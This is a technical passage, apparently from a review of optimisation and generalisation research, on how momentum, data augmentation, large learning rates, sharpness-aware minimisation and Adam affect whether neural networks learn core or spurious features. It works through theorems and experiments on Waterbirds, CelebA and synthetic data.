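A second reset experiment, on Waterbirds, gives the momentum explanation more support. When Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser after the balanced stage, the network soon learned the spurious feature and its accuracy fell quickly. However, the stored gradients seem unlikely to act for long. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the value in the synthetic runs, only about 1.5% of the old average remains after 40 steps, roughly the length of one expansion on Waterbirds. Momentum might help mainly by keeping the first few steps on the new data from undoing what the network has learned.

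### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as flipped or cropped images. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) studies how this changes which features a two-layer network learns. The data have K core features, or "views", such as cows facing left and cows facing right. Each example contains one view, multiplied by the label, and a patch of strong Gaussian noise of size σ_ξ. One view is common and the others are rare.

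The network applies every neuron to every patch, as in Deng and colleagues' model. Near zero, the activation behaves like z^q with q of at least 3. At q = 3, the alignment with view k again grows in proportion to its own square, at a rate set by ρ_k, the fraction of examples that contain the view. The network therefore learns the view after a time of order

1/(σ_0ρ_k).

It can also fit an example by memorising its noise. Only one of the n examples contains that particular noise, so memorising it takes a time of order

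n/(σ_0σ_ξ³).

The network learns a view before memorising the examples that contain it if the number of those examples, nρ_k, is well above σ_ξ³. Suppose n = 1,000 and σ_ξ = 5, so σ_ξ³ = 125. Ignoring constants, the network would learn a view that appears in 500 examples, but would memorise the examples instead if the view appeared in only 50.

Shen and colleagues prove both outcomes for gradient descent. In Theorem 3, there is no augmentation and every rare view appears in too few training examples. The network reaches a fixed positive margin on all training examples without learning any rare view, and it misclassifies close to half of the new examples that contain rare views. In Theorem 4, the augmentation turns each view into every other view, so each one appears in n of the nK training examples. The network learns all the views, and its test error is close to zero. Both theorems assume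 far more input dimensions than examples. They also describe the network only when it first fits the training set, so they don't rule out that it would learn the rare views without augmentation if it trained longer.

The theorems show how augmentation can help a network learn a rare core feature instead of memorising examples. Shen and colleagues only sketch the effect on a spurious feature. If the feature appears in a fraction p₊ of positive examples and a smaller fraction p₋ of negative ones, its early growth rate is proportional to p₊ − p₋. This difference plays the same role as 2α − 1, and an augmentation that made the feature equally common in both classes would reduce the difference to zero.

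One experiment suggests that augmentation can help even when the spurious feature still predicts the label. Researchers added the same row of random pixels to photographs of cats and dogs, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. They then trained a ResNet20 while moving only this row, by up to two pixels in each pass. When the starting rows were far apart, the possible positions for cats and dogs never overlapped, so the row's position predicted the label as well as before. Moving the row still improved accuracy on new images without it, which means that the network had learned more about cats and dogs.

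The two-layer model can't explain this result. It sums each neuron's response over all patches, so its output doesn't depend on where a patch is, and it couldn't use a row that differs only in position to predict the label. A plausible explanation is that the shifts make the position harder to learn, as a lower β_s or a higher complexity would, but nobody has derived this for the network in the experiment.

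Standard augmentation doesn't always help the worst group. On Waterbirds, Deng and colleagues found that it raised PDE's worst-group accuracy from 88.9% to 90.3% but lowered group DRO's from 86.7% to 85.7%.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate η multiplies the growth rates of both features. When the steps are very small, doubling η makes both features grow twice as fast and doesn't change their order. If a large learning rate favours the core feature, it must be because the steps are too big for the small-step approximation to hold.

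*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that the learning rate has a strong effect in deeper networks. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, and the next table gives the lowest and highest accuracies across the learning rates in each experiment. These are worst-group accuracies for CelebA and, for the other experiments, accuracies on data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label.

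| Task | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities, α = 0.9 | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Coloured digits, α = 0.975 | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits, α = 0.975 | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Digits paired with photographs, α = 0.9 | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer (pretrained) | 40.9% | 48.2% |

According to the paper, once the network has learned the spurious feature, a large learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network makes wrong predictions with high confidence on the minority group. Proposition 1 considers a network that follows the spurious feature, with its outputs multiplied by k. As k grows, the minority's loss rises in proportion to k, while the majority's loss shrinks exponentially. The minority then accounts for almost all of the loss in a batch.

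This proposition is about the loss, but the gradient depends on g_i, which can't exceed 1. Suppose α = 0.9 and a large step takes S from its ceiling of 2.2 to 5 before the network has learned any of the core feature. The combined weight on the core feature, G_maj + G_min, falls from 0.18 to about 0.11, so the overshoot at first weakens the core gradient. But G_maj − G_min falls from zero to about −0.09, so the next steps shrink the spurious feature. Once S drops below its ceiling, the core gradient is larger than it was at the ceiling. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggested a similar overshoot to explain how the core feature escapes suppression in their XOR simulations.

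A second proposition divides the network into a core part, a spurious part and a remainder. It shows that when the outputs are large, the spurious part gets much larger gradients than the core part. But it assumes that the core part has already converged, which sets that part's gradient on minority examples to zero, so it can describe how training disrupts spurious neurons but not how a core feature starts to grow.

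The paper also followed individual neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits. At a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all neurons that responded more to the digit than to the colour after about ten steps still did at the end of training, while those that responded more to the colour were much less likely to continue doing so. In a smaller network, single large updates sharply reduced a neuron's reliance on colour. Across learning rates, accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from minority examples. These observations fit the proposed mechanism, but the correlation can't establish it, because changing the learning rate changes many other things too.

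### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the network's weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) find that SAM gives training examples more equal weight in the gradient and slows the learning of features the network has already learned well.

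The analysis of these effects uses a small three-layer network with an easy feature and a hard one, both of which always predict the label. For simplicity, SAM's first move changes only the output weights. Suppose the easy feature's hidden output and output weight both equal √3, giving a margin of 3, and the hard feature contributes almost nothing. With ρ = 0.5, the uphill move lowers the easy feature's output weight from 1.73 to 1.23 and the margin to 2.1. This raises g_i from 0.047 to 0.106, so the hard feature's gradient more than doubles. The gradient for the easy feature's hidden weights becomes only about 1.6 times as large, because it is multiplied by the reduced output weight.

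The calculation assumes that the spurious feature always predicts the label correctly. If the data include a minority group for which it doesn't, the full-batch gradient on the spurious output weight is zero once S reaches its maximum. The uphill step then no longer weakens the spurious feature, so the advantage may be smaller on the datasets where we most want it.

Springer and colleagues measured what larger networks had learned by retraining the last layer and recording the error on each feature. They called the feature with the higher error after ordinary training the hard one. In a three-layer network trained from scratch on digits paired with photographs, SAM reduced the error on the photograph from 12.7% to 10.2%. On Waterbirds, the hard feature was the background, probably because the network had been pretrained on photographs of objects. SAM reduced the error on the bird from 11.7%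 to 7.8% and on the background from 21.8% to 19.7%. The core feature improved, but it was already the easier of the two, so this result doesn't show that SAM helps when the spurious feature is easier.

In the experiments of *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, an adaptive version of SAM was less accurate than ordinary training with a large learning rate. On ten classes of digits paired with photographs, its best accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 47.5% for ordinary training at the best learning rate. On coloured digits, the two methods were almost equal, at 91.0% and 92.2%.

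### Adam and gradient descent

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. Without the running averages, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by η against the sign of its gradient. A weight with a tiny gradient then moves as far as one with a large gradient.

*The Rich and the Simple* proves that gradient descent and sign descent can lead a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights to use different features. In its data, one class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below. The horizontal position alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary also uses the vertical position. Under gradient descent with very small steps, every neuron ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, so the network ignores the vertical position and its boundary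 is straight. Under sign descent, neurons with positive output weights end up pointing diagonally, which gives a bent boundary that uses both features. The paper also proves that, under some conditions on the clusters, a bent boundary of this kind has a lower test error than the straight one.

The proofs use infinite data and a linear loss, for which every g_i is constant, so the advantage of sign descent doesn't depend on how well the network already classifies each example. Both features are also informative, so the theorems don't show that Adam learns a core feature rather than a spurious one.

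Applying sign descent to Deng and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of what would happen with a spurious feature, assuming that the input axes line up with the two features. The core gradient is always positive, so c_j rises by η at every step. The spurious alignment rises at the same speed until S reaches its ceiling, and S then stays near that level. If both alignments start close to zero, the core contribution takes β_s/β_c times as many steps as S to reach the same level, or five times as many at the strengths in the synthetic experiment. Under gradient descent, it would take at least 120 times as many.

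This estimate leaves out the noise. On a fixed training set, sign descent would also move the weights by η at each step along every noise direction with a small but consistent gradient, so the network might memorise the minority examples sooner. Sign descent also gives different results when we rotate the inputs, and the features in real images rarely line up with the input axes.

Adam nevertheless does better in experiments. As we saw earlier, the hidden layer held much more of the core feature after training with Adam than with SGD on Qiu and colleagues' Boolean data. *The Rich and the Simple* also reports better worst-group accuracy with Adam on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. These networks are deeper than the one in the theorems, and they train on finite data with a loss whose gradient shrinks as the network learns the examples. The proved mechanism may therefore explain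 only part of Adam's advantage.
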